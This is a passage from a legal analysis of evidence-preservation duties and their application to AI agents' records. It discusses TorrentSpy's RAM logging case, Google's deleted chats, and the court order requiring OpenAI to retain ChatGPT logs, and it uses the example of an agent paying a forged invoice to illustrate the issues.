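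The court asked TorrentSpy whether it could start keeping a log. The Rothken Law Firm's *Defendants' Further and Supplemental Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2007) gives the owners' answers. They used Microsoft web server software with a built-in logging function, which they had never turned on. Turning it on would be easy, they said, but it would produce 30 to 40 gigabytes of data a day, and they had nowhere to store it. They needed about 12 hours to transfer 9 gigabytes from their servers in Amsterdam, so each day's log would have taken roughly two days to download. With logging on, they expected the site to crash several times a day instead of once a week. They estimated that new storage would cost over $10,000 and take two weeks' work, or cost over $50,000 if they had to leave their hosting company. They also objected to serving as investigators for the studios, regardless of the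 cost.

Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Chooljian did not find this evidence of burden credible. On 29 May 2007 she ordered TorrentSpy to begin recording which dot-torrent files visitors requested and when, with the visitors' internet addresses masked. She refused to punish the company for not having logged earlier, because no precedent or court order had required it to.

TorrentSpy asked the district judge to overturn the order, but Cooper (2007) upheld it that August in *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell*. Each visitor's request passed through the server's random access memory, or RAM, the working memory that a computer continually overwrites. The data could stay there for up to six hours. Cooper had to decide whether data held this way counted as "electronically stored information" under Rule 34.

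Cooper gave three reasons for holding that data in the server's memory was stored under Rule 34. First, dictionaries define storing as placing something in a location, including computer memory, for later use or disposal, and the server held each request in memory for that purpose. Second, the drafters meant the rule's wording broadly and required only a medium from which someone can obtain the data, which TorrentSpy could do by copying it. Third, a federal appeals court had held in *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993) that software loaded into memory is "fixed" under copyright law, which requires more than a fleeting existence. Cooper reasoned that memory was therefore permanent enough for Rule 34 too.

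Cooper's opinion does not mention her ReplayTV ruling. Chooljian had dealt with the point and, according to Proskauer, answered that a log of data already held in memory is not a new document. The cases do differ. SONICblue had no software to gather the viewing data, and most of what the studios wanted happened on machines in customers' homes. TorrentSpy already had the data and could have saved it with an existing function. Its servers used visitors' requests to return results, and its owners passed information from those requests to advertisers.

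Both judges tried to limit the ruling's reach. Chooljian wrote that it "should not be read to require litigants in all cases" to keep data that exists only in memory. She relied on how central the evidence was, the lack of any other way to get it, and TorrentSpy's failure to prove a serious burden. Cooper added that the decision imposed no duty on websites outside the case. It bound these defendants, after a court order and careful consideration of how much compliance would burden them.

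This limit matters more to the monitoring argument than the holding about memory does. The third premise requires a duty that applies to every company as soon as it foresees a lawsuit, which could change how companies build agents. *Bunnell* supports only an order against one company, made by a judge after evidence and argument, and usually long after the incident.

### The objections, and how the case ended

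The order alarmed many lawyers. e-Discovery Team's *District Court in LA Decides Computer RAM Memory Must Be Preserved* (2007) reported heavy criticism from computer experts and litigators, and became the blog's most popular post. LLRX's *E-Discovery Update* (2007) called the order unprecedented. Rogers (2007) responded in *The Sky Is Not Falling!* by pointing out that the server could have recorded the requests on its hard drive if its owners had turned on logging.

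The fullest criticism is a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2009), a digital civil liberties group, filed on appeal with two other organisations. The brief argued that the 2006 amendments were supposed to treat electronic evidence the same as paper. It said that no litigant expects to break the law by wiping a whiteboard, and no court would order a company to film its staff meetings, even if the meetings were relevant and the camera was cheap. But almost everything a computer does passes through memory, including every keystroke and internet phone call. The brief argued that, on Cooper's reading, a company under a legal hold would therefore have to record calls on a digital phone system but not on an analogue one.

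The brief also disputed Cooper's reading of the text, arguing that "stored" has to exclude something. The drafters knew about memory in 2006, but all their examples, such as emails and spreadsheets, were of data on lasting media. Copyright law's idea of a "fixed" work serves a different purpose, and even in copyright law the question is less settled than Cooper suggested. In 2008 another appeals court, in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, found that video data which passed through a buffer in about a second was not fixed.

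The foundation was right that Cooper's limit does not follow from her holding. If data in memory is electronically stored information (ESI), it is ESI in every lawsuit, not only in "this case". But the consequences are milder than the foundation feared, because a party can demand ESI only if it is relevant and the demand is proportionate. Since 2015, Rule 37(e) has also penalised the loss of ESI only where the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and hardly anyone would say those steps include recording every keystroke.

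The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the appeal of the logging order. Soon after Cooper's decision, TorrentSpy blocked visitors from the United States. In December 2007 she entered judgment against the operators without a trial. According to *Terminating Sanctions Warranted for Willful Spoliation of Evidence* (2007), they had deleted or altered forum posts, removed directory headings that named copyrighted works, destroyed users' internet addresses and withheld the identities of the site's moderators. The site closed permanently in March 2008. Two months later Cooper awarded the studios $30,000 for each of 3,699 films, a total of $110,970,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defunct TorrentSpy kicked while down* (2008).

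Cooper punished the operators for destroying and hiding evidence they had, and for lying about it under oath, so the $111 million was not a penalty for failing to log. Her decision on memory is one district judge's view, and other judges may follow or ignore it.

In a later case that took a similar course, record companies sued Tofig Kurbanov in Virginia. Kurbanov, a Russian, ran two sites that turned YouTube videos into music files. In 2021 a magistrate judge ordered him to preserve and produce data from his web servers, and the district judge affirmed the order. Kurbanov refused to cooperate with discovery and lost by default (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. Kurbanov*, 2021). He dropped his appeal against the resulting $83 million judgment in 2023 because he had run out of money, according to Cooke's *Russian stream-ripper abandons appeal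 of $83 million label litigation* (2023).

TorrentSpy and Kurbanov were accused of large-scale piracy, and both had an obvious motive not to keep logs. New England Biz Law Update's *Troubling RAMifications?* (2007) mentions an allegation that TorrentSpy deliberately used memory to conceal what its visitors did. A judge might well hesitate to extend these orders to an industrial distributor that never thought to record its agent's tool calls, because it is a more sympathetic party.

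### Waveforms, missing images and disappearing chats

*Convolve, Inc. v. Compaq Comput. Corp* (2004), a case in the federal district court in Manhattan over trade secrets for making disk drives faster or quieter, also involved short-lived data. Engineers at Seagate, one of the defendants, tuned drives while watching waveforms on an oscilloscope. Each adjustment replaced the previous waveform, and nobody saved any of them. The judge refused to impose sanctions because Seagate had never had a business reason to keep the waveforms, even briefly, and saving them would have taken "heroic efforts" (quoted in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief). He contrasted the waveforms with emails, which normally survive for a while unless someone deletes them. He did not decide what would happen if a party ignored an order to preserve short-lived data.

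*Phillips v. Netblue*, a 2007 case in northern California, was about junk email. The plaintiff had saved the emails he was suing over, but they linked to images on other people's servers, and those images were gone by the time of the lawsuit. Netblue asked the court to dismiss the case because he had not saved the images. The court refused. He had kept the emails as he received them, and Netblue was really complaining that he had not gathered more evidence, which the duty to preserve does not require.

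Google lost a dispute of this kind in March 2023. Its employees used an internal chat service that deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on. When app developers and others sued Google over its Play Store, the company told employees under a legal hold to save relevant chats but did not turn the history on for all of them, though it could have. Each employee therefore had to decide which messages might matter. Judge James Donato held that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats. Judges in the US government's two antitrust cases against Google also criticised the practice, in 2024 and 2025, but neither imposed a penalty for it.

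Google already stored each chat message as a record that its recipient could open and read for a day, and only a default setting then deleted it. This weakens the argument Google's lawyers could have made, much as TorrentSpy did about its log, that keeping the chats meant creating an archive the company had never wanted. The 2025 order that made OpenAI keep its chat logs also concerned records that the company was already storing and would otherwise have deleted.

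The decisions depend on whether the data was ever in the party's own systems and how hard it would have been to keep. ReplayTV had never held the viewing data, and Phillips had never held the missing images. Google held its chats and could easily have kept them. Seagate's waveforms and TorrentSpy's requests fall in between, because they existed temporarily in the companies' equipment but nobody meant to keep them. Seagate was under no order and had no simple way to save its waveforms. TorrentSpy had a logging function, but the court did not penalize it for the period before it was ordered to use that function.

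Professional guidance leans the same way. The Sedona Conference is a research institute whose working groups of judges and lawyers publish recommendations that courts often cite. *The Sedona Principles* (third edition, 2018) says that a party should not have to preserve deleted, fragmented or residual data unless the other side shows special need and relevance. The institute's *Commentary on Ephemeral Messaging* (2021) accepts that companies can have good reasons, such as privacy, for using messages that delete themselves, and recommends that a litigant's duties regarding them be reasonable and proportionate. Judges in the Seventh Circuit drew up discovery principles that list data in memory as generally not discoverable. A party that wants such data has to raise the matter early and explain why.

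Once a dispute is foreseeable, a company probably has to stop its software from deleting relevant records that the software already creates. The company does not have to start keeping a new log on its own initiative, but a judge may order it to do so if the evidence is important enough and the cost is modest.

### What the line means for an agent's records

Once the distributor's clerk finds the error on 10 March, the duty also covers relevant later records, such as those of runs in which a supplier's bank details change.

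In each of those runs, the distributor's software already holds the encrypted reasoning until the run ends, so a small change to the program would preserve it. This is much closer to Google's chats than to Seagate's waveforms, and a court would probably expect the distributor to make the change. The distributor could reasonably argue under *Convolve* that it cannot read the data and has no use for it after the run, but that argument gets weaker as storage gets cheaper.

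The distributor's position is different if its software can record the arguments of every tool call but nobody ever turned that feature on. This is almost exactly TorrentSpy's situation. Chooljian's refusal to punish TorrentSpy for its earlier failure to keep logs suggests that the distributor breaks no rule by leaving the feature off, at least until someone asks for the data. A judge who follows *Bunnell* could then order the distributor to turn it on.

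Such an order produces records only from the day the judge makes it. TorrentSpy's owners complained that collecting addresses in 2007 would not show what visitors had done before, and the objection is stronger where the dispute concerns a single payment. A log of the agent's runs in June could show how it generally handles a change of bank details. That would help the distributor if it were suing the company that sold it the agent, but it would be of almost no use to a supplier who wants its invoice paid.

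Turning an existing log off after 10 March would be far riskier than never having turned it on. A month before the hearing on the studios' motion, TorrentSpy began routing its visitors' requests through an outside company called Panther, so that they no longer reached TorrentSpy's own memory. It told the court that Panther kept no logs. Cooper accepted Chooljian's finding that TorrentSpy still controlled the data because it could switch the routing back at any time. Chooljian had considered the timing of the change. A distributor that moved its agent to a zero-retention service the week after discovering a fraud could expect similar suspicion.

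If the distributor receives only a summary of the reasoning and saves that summary, it has kept what it received, as Phillips did with his emails. It would not have to try to extract more of the reasoning from the model. The raw text existed on the developer's machines, at least long enough to produce the summary, and under Cooper's reading it was stored there. If the developer had a duty to preserve the reasoning, keeping the summary would not excuse deleting the original, because the summary may leave out the sentence about the account number.

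If the model paid the invoice without writing anything about the new bank details, there is no written record of its reasons. The supplier might ask the court to make the distributor question the agent about why it accepted the account. ReplayTV is a good argument against that request, because the agent's reply would be a new document, written for the lawsuit by a model guessing at its own earlier behaviour from whatever records it was given.

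The rules give the supplier better options. It can send the distributor written questions and examine a company representative under oath, so it can make the people who set up the agent explain how it was supposed to work. Rule 34 also allows a party to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" stored information, and an expert could rely on that wording to ask for a test in which the agent receives the forged email again. The test would be evidence of how the agent tends to behave, though it could not establish what happened on 1 March.

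### The cost of saving text and the cost of saving activations

The ruling in *Bunnell* depended as much on the burden of keeping the log as on the meaning of "stored," so the size of an agent's records matters. Language models process text in tokens, pieces of a word that average about four characters in English. A long run of 200,000 tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes, is therefore about 0.8 megabytes of plain text. TorrentSpy estimated that its log would take up 30 to 40 gigabytes a day, enough space for the full text of 37,500 to 50,000 such runs. A company would have a hard time convincing a judge in 2026 that it could not afford to save its agent's text.

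Saving the model's internal activations takes far more storage than saving the text. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, for example, each layer passes on a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, saving one list per layer takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes per token. That comes to 262 gigabytes for the whole run, roughly 330,000 times the size of the text. This count leaves out the many intermediate numbers that each layer also computes.

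The table applies this to a company whose agent completes 100 runs of this length a day, assuming storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month.

| What the company saves | One run | One year of runs | Monthly cost of storing that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.8 MB | 29 GB | $0.58 |
| One activation list per layer | 262 GB | 9.6 million GB | About $191,000 |

Storing the activations of a single run would cost about $5 a month, which is little in a dispute over $180,000. But on 1 March nobody knew which run would matter, so the developer would have had to copy activations out of its processors for every run of every customer, as the model worked. The *Convolve* judge called that sort of effort heroic, and the developer has no business reason to keep the data. Activations sit in memory for a moment, so Cooper's phrase "however temporarily" literally covers them, but an order for routine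 capture seems very unlikely to survive the weighing of burden that she also required. The key/value tensors that some developers hold for up to 24 hours are an exception. They can last longer than TorrentSpy's six hours, and a developer that learned of a dispute the same day could in principle save the ones it still had.

For most purposes, keeping the model and the text of its runs preserves the same information and takes less storage. A model's activations follow from its parameters and the text it processes, apart from small numerical differences between computations. Anyone who has the exact model and the complete text of a run, including the raw reasoning, can therefore recompute them. A model of the size in this example has roughly 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is little more than half the size of the activations from one run, and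 a single copy of the model would serve for every run it ever performed. A judge who wanted activations to be available to experts would do better to stop the developer from deleting a retired model. The developer could comply without creating any new data, because the parameters are already on its disks.

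## The order that made OpenAI keep its chat logs

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats. The news publishers suing OpenAI had asked for the order, which covered a service with hundreds of millions of users. It is the largest test so far of a court's power to make an AI company keep its records. Wang did not face the question in *Bunnell*, because OpenAI was already storing the chats.

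### From a refusal to a two-page order

The New York Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024, a month after suing it, to demand that it preserve users' requests and the models' answers, according to a joint July 2026 motion by the Times and the other publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI replied that February that keeping every ChatGPT conversation indefinitely would be overly burdensome and "not feasible". The Times did not object to this for ten months, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). In January 2025, the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs.

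The publishers claim that ChatGPT infringes their copyrights when it reproduces their articles for users, so its answers are direct evidence. OpenAI told the court that it had no way to save only the chats that contained those articles. At a conference on 22 January, Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation". But she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and asked for the legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI's lawyers mentioned users' wishes and the many privacy laws that provide for deletion.

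The publishers tried again in May, in a letter that accused OpenAI of deleting large batches of chats in response to events in the lawsuit. Wang's *Order* (2025) is dated 13 May, the day after the letter was filed. She noted that OpenAI still had not told her whether it would set the deleted chats aside without an order, and that there seemed to be a significant number of them. She directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI calls the publishers' accusation fabricated and complains that Wang acted before it could answer the letter.

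Two days later, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it was keeping tens of billions of chats anyway, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang pointed out in her second *Order* (2025), dated 16 May, that this assumes the deleted chats resemble the ones OpenAI keeps. She repeated a hypothetical from the January conference, in which someone uses ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If enough people did this, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the infringement. Wang did not decide whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate, and asked both sides to suggest a way to test whether the deleted chats differed from those OpenAI kept.

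OpenAI took its objection to District Judge Sidney Stein in June. It argued that a court should not order preservation without a substantial reason to think it would be useful, and that the publishers had only speculated about users hiding what they had done. It also argued that, by the publishers' implicit admission, at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to their claims. Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he ruled that it was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

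This sets a low bar, because a plausible guess about some users' behaviour was enough to suspend deletion for nearly all of them. The best argument for the judges' approach is that OpenAI can delete the chats later if an order proves unnecessary, but nobody can recover deleted chats if a refusal proves wrong.

### What OpenAI had to keep

Wang's written order named no products. According to OpenAI's filing, she limited it at a hearing on 27 May to the text of prompts and answers in consumer chats and API requests. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) told customers which products this covered. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*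 (2025).

| Data | While the order was in force | Since the October agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats that users deleted, and temporary chats | Kept | OpenAI deletes new ones within 30 days but keeps those already set aside |
| ChatGPT Team chats that users deleted | Kept | As for consumer chats |
| API prompts and outputs on ordinary terms | Kept beyond the usual 30 days | Normal deletion of new data resumes; OpenAI keeps what it set aside |
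| API requests under zero data retention | Exempt, because OpenAI does not store them | Exempt |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Exempt | Exempt |
| Covered requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | Kept | OpenAI no longer has to keep even the data it set aside |
| Accounts linked to 89 listed web domains | Kept if otherwise covered | Still kept, including new data, wherever the request comes from |

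Chats that users left in their history were not at issue, because OpenAI was keeping them anyway.

The order was in force for 136 days. OpenAI says the data it still holds dates from April to September 2025, although Wang did not issue the order until 13 May. The data probably starts in April because chats deleted in the second half of that month were still in the 30-day queue for permanent deletion.

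The publishers first demanded that OpenAI keep everything, but the duty to preserve new data now covers only the 89 domains. The agreement does not include the publishers' reasons for choosing these domains, but most look like small news sites. A plausible guess is that the publishers suspect them of using ChatGPT to rewrite other people's articles.

OpenAI stored the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited team of its legal and security staff could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The publishers had no automatic right to see it. Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang repeatedly gave assurances at the 27 May hearing that users' data would not become public and that the order was "not forever".

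Of the data in the table, API data matters most for agents such as the distributor's. If that agent had run on an OpenAI model in June 2025, under ordinary terms, OpenAI would have had to keep the text of every request and response. An agent's software sends the result of each tool call back to the model in the next request, so the text would have included the forged email, the second agent's reassuring reply and the model's instruction to pay. Under a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI would have kept none of this. Wang did not make OpenAI start storing data for customers with such agreements, though a judge who followed *Bunnell* might at least have considered it.

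OpenAI objected in particular to including API data. It argued that API customers cannot ask it to delete a single embarrassing request, because it deletes all API logs after 30 days whatever they contain. The worry about users deleting logs to hide what they had done therefore didn't apply, in its view. It also said nobody had explained why a software developer would use the API to read newspaper articles. Wang kept API data in the order anyway.

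OpenAI has the better argument about the reason Wang gave for the order, but there was another possible reason for it. The publishers could sample years of consumer chats even if OpenAI continued to delete some of them, but there were hardly any old API logs to sample. Without an order, they could never have examined more than the last month of API use. Neither of the large sets of logs that Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over came from the API, and nobody in the lawsuit has yet had to look at the several months of records that OpenAI kept of other companies' agents and software.

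### Twenty million chats and 19 billion redactions

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of the chats. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), they first asked for 1.4 billion chats, then for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI would exclude business customers' data and draw the sample at random from consumer chats dated December 2022 to November 2024. The sample would therefore come mainly from chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business.

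In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, not just the chats that matched the publishers' text. In a letter asking her to reconsider, OpenAI (2025) relied on the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the chats contained relevant text, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The publishers had since raised their estimate of the relevant share to 14% to 24%, citing a study that classified that proportion of ChatGPT conversations as "Seeking Information". OpenAI answered that this category includes questions such as how to poach an egg. It also pointed out that the Times had recently called it disproportionate to hand over about 82,000 logs of its own employees' ChatExplorer chats.

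OpenAI's strongest argument was about privacy. Its software removed names and other direct identifiers but was not designed to remove private content such as medical details, trading strategies or confidential source code. OpenAI compared the demand to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. In their letter, News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a "pretext" for withholding evidence. A Times spokesperson said in Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy* that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI would anonymise the chats itself and a protective order would restrict their use.

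Wang refused to reconsider. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that she thought three safeguards were enough: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. She was also suspicious of OpenAI's change of position, writing that if it had never meant to hand over all 20 million chats, it should not have spent time and money removing identifying details from all of them.

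OpenAI argued to Stein in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed on 10 December, that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against relevance. OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded telephone calls, but Stein answered that ChatGPT users have a weaker privacy interest than the people recorded, because users give their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company retains them in the normal course of its business. He also found no precedent requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

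By then OpenAI had already delivered the sample, on 15 December, after an AI tool had applied more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 for each of the 20 million chats. At a hearing in January, Wang called this "mind boggling" and said OpenAI had added layers of redaction until the data was "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the end of fact discovery. The publishers say this version still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made searching harder.

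In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. Bloomberg Law reports that they date from before the company introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles, so they may show what ChatGPT did without it. They appear to be two collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, that OpenAI had assembled for Giraffe, an internal project on the reproduction of copyrighted text. According to the publishers, OpenAI had removed identifying details from these chats long before it told the court that doing so for 20 million chats would be slow and costly. OpenAI told the publishers in May 2026 that they had been able to inspect the larger collection since April 2025.

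### Whether OpenAI obeyed

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what a lawyer for the Daily News called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, substantial reproduction of their articles. They also want the court to tell the jury about this finding and to make OpenAI pay their costs. No court has accepted the motion's allegations.

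The publishers allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs, along with billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had told it not to save. They also allege that on at least 24 occasions OpenAI compressed consumer chats, tens of billions in total, which made them unsearchable.

A 30-day deletion setting destroys virtually all API logs if nobody suspends it, so the allegation about those logs is less dramatic than it sounds. The question is whether OpenAI should have suspended the setting when the Times sued, and OpenAI will presumably say that the Times has known about it since February 2024. Compression doesn't destroy records, and Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer, described in a sworn declaration how the company would retrieve and decompress them to build the sample of 20 million chats. The publishers' complaint about compression is therefore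 that OpenAI made the chats expensive to use while wrongly denying that it had tools to search them first.

The more serious allegation is that deletions continued after 13 May 2025. The evidence comes from the sample of chats that the two sides had agreed on. OpenAI later could not produce about 5% of them, roughly a million, because its systems had deleted them, so it substituted other chats. It also replaced 731,402 chats because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at more than two million chats, or 10% of the sample, but the two groups add up to about 1.7 million, or a little under 9%.

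The publishers say that OpenAI deleted the missing chats while the preservation order was in force. Deleting chats after 26 September 2025 would not have breached the order, unless they came from the listed accounts. But it could still have been wrongful, because the October agreement did not change the ordinary duty to preserve evidence.

The publishers questioned Monaco again under oath in April 2026, as OpenAI's official witness. They summarise his testimony as an admission that OpenAI considered complying with the order, decided that it would be difficult, and took no steps. His answer is blacked out in the public copy of the motion. The summary is hard to reconcile with the October agreement, which the publishers signed. That agreement refers to "segregated data tables that OpenAI created in response to the Preservation Order", so OpenAI evidently kept some data.

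A June 2025 filing suggests how both accounts might be partly true. OpenAI told Stein that obeying the order as written would take months of engineering work, and that meanwhile it had taken the steps "immediately available", which preserved the text of consumer chats and API requests. It believed Wang had accepted this as the limit of the order at the 27 May hearing. OpenAI may have saved the chats that were easy to divert and let its other systems go on deleting. Wang has not said she would regard that as compliance, and in February 2026 she told the parties there was still an "ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

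OpenAI replied to the sanctions motion in August 2026. According to *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026), it accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case". It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American history. OpenAI also argued that the motion mischaracterises events and treats routine practices as misconduct, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

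More than a year and a half after a plainly worded two-page order, the public still does not know whether OpenAI obeyed it. Only OpenAI could see what its systems were deleting. The publishers had capable lawyers, access to a judge and the right to question OpenAI's staff under oath, but they still had to rely on employees' descriptions of those systems. At the 27 May hearing, Wang also backed OpenAI's proposal for a test comparing deleted chats with retained ones. The motion describes the results, but they are also blacked out in the public copy.

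The most informative check happened almost by accident, when the publishers asked for a fixed list of chats that should have existed and some were missing. Somebody overseeing AI agents could do this deliberately by recording the identifiers of a few thousand runs as they happen and asking the developer for those runs some months later. This would test compliance better than a sworn declaration, though it would show only that records were missing, not what they contained.

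### Whether it was surveillance

Two ChatGPT users tried to join the case to oppose the May order. Slashdot reports that Wang turned down the first, who was acting for his company, because a company needs a lawyer to file such a request. The second, Aidan Hunt, wrote that he sometimes gave ChatGPT highly sensitive personal and commercial information. He argued that the order had created a "nationwide mass surveillance program", and that users had received no warning that OpenAI was keeping chats they had deleted or thought were anonymous.

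Wang refused his request too. According to Briefly's *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*, she insisted that nobody could interpret her order as enabling mass surveillance. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought the order posed "genuine risks to user privacy", in itself and as a precedent for other lawsuits.

Wang was right that her order was not surveillance, if surveillance means watching people. The order did not require anyone to read the chats, and the few OpenAI employees who could open them needed a legal reason to do so. The publishers never got to search the segregated data for suspicious behaviour. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced newspaper articles, and even for that they worked from samples.

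Hunt's underlying complaint is harder to dismiss. A user who starts a temporary chat relies on OpenAI's promise to delete it, and Wang's order made OpenAI break that promise to users nobody suspected of wrongdoing. The harm doesn't depend on anyone reading the chat, because a stored chat can leak and another court can demand it. Stein's comparison with wiretaps doesn't answer this complaint either. He reasoned that OpenAI retains users' conversations in the normal course of its business. That is true of most of the 20 million chats, but not of the deleted and temporary chats covered by the May order, which OpenAI would normally have erased.

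An order like this one is a limited check on AI agents because it preserves records without requiring anyone to review them. If a customer's agent had paid a forger in June 2025, the record might have gone into OpenAI's segregated store. The staff with access could have opened it if the victim had sued and asked for it, but until then they would have had no reason to look for it.

OpenAI's plans could make such a store much less useful. In its November 2025 post opposing the production of the 20 million chats, OpenAI said it was developing client-side encryption, which would make a user's chats inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". It also planned to detect safety problems with fully automated systems and have a small team review only serious misuse and critical risks. A judge could still order OpenAI to preserve encrypted chats, but neither OpenAI nor the other side's lawyers could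 read them without the users' keys.

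## Who holds the record when several companies run one agent

The publishers could ask Wang to stop OpenAI's deletions because OpenAI was a defendant. If the supplier sues the distributor over its unpaid invoice, the developer of the agent's model will probably not be a party, even though it may hold the most revealing record of the payment. The monitoring argument's fourth premise is that the duty to preserve binds whoever holds the record, so the duty would have to bind the developer too.

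### What counts as control

Under Rule 34, a party can demand electronically stored information in the other side's "possession, custody, or control", and the duty to preserve has the same limit. The distributor plainly possesses the files on its own servers. "Control" can extend to data that another company holds, but the rules do not define the word and federal courts disagree about it. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Rule 34 and Rule 45 "Possession, Custody, or Control"* (2024) identifies three tests that the courts use.

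Under the legal-right test, a party controls data held elsewhere only if it has a right to obtain it, for example under a contract. Some courts in eight federal circuits use this test, including courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Other courts, following *Silvestri v. General Motors*, a 2001 appeals decision, also require a party to warn its opponent if it cannot preserve relevant evidence because somebody else has it.

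New York's federal courts use a broader test, under which a party controls whatever it has the "practical ability" to get. The law firm Sidley reports that a magistrate judge in *Signify v. TP-Link* (2022) took this to include "a party's ability to obtain documents on demand". Courts in the Tenth Circuit have used all three tests. The Sedona Conference wants courts to abandon practical ability, because some judges have used it to hold parties responsible for data they could not get. Judge Xavier Rodriguez has questioned how well either main test suits data on employees' phones, and argues for amending the rules.

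Suppose the distributor's model comes from OpenAI, which may store two kinds of customer content. The first is "application state", the data a feature needs, such as a saved response or a hosted agent's session. Customers can retrieve this data, and almost any court would consider it within the distributor's control. The second is abuse monitoring logs, which OpenAI keeps to enforce its own policies and which customers apparently cannot retrieve.

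In California, those logs would probably be outside the distributor's control. In New York, the supplier could argue that the distributor only had to ask OpenAI to hold them. Subject to Inquiry says a court may well find control where a company can ask its vendor to suspend deletion, but that companies which only license an AI tool may be too distant from its data. The supplier's argument is weak if "on demand" means what it appears to mean, since OpenAI is free to refuse a request. But asking takes one email, and a distributor that never asked would struggle to prove that OpenAI would have refused.

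English procedure is closer to the legal-right test, because a party controls a document if it has a right to possess, inspect or copy it. EU data protection law may give a European deployer something like that right. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires a developer that handles personal data on a deployer's behalf to follow the deployer's documented instructions. An instruction to keep the records of the 1 March run for longer would seem to be covered, except for logs that the developer keeps for its own purposes.

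### Five holders of one payment

The table assumes that the clerk finds the error on 10 March and that the supplier later sues only the distributor.

| Holder | Its records of the run | Party to the suit? | When it learns of the dispute | When its copy disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | Instructions, clerk's prompt, action log, summary or encrypted copy of the reasoning | Yes | 10 March | When its own settings delete it |
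| Developer | Prompts, outputs and, at least briefly, the raw reasoning | No | When somebody tells it | Usually between the same day and 55 days later |
| Cloud company, if the distributor reaches the model through one | Prompts and outputs | No | When somebody tells it | Often within 30 days |
| Bank, which provides the payment tool | Payment order and confirmation | No | When the distributor tries to recall the money | After five years for most wire transfers |
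| Operator of the second agent | What that agent checked before it replied | No | When somebody tells it | On a schedule the distributor may not know |

The bank's record is the best preserved, because US rules require banks to keep details of most wire transfers of $3,000 or more for five years, but it contains the least information about the agent. The record of the second agent's run is probably the easiest to lose, and it is the only evidence of whether that agent checked the forged email. That agent may also run on a different developer's model, which would make that developer a sixth record holder.

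When an agent uses outside tools, records may also be held by companies the distributor has overlooked. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to such tools. Under OpenAI's terms, the tool provider's own retention policy applies to data sent to its tool. Anthropic excludes its MCP connector from zero data retention. If a distributor with a zero-retention agreement uses the connector to search its supplier database, Anthropic may have a copy of the search even though the distributor believes nobody kept one.

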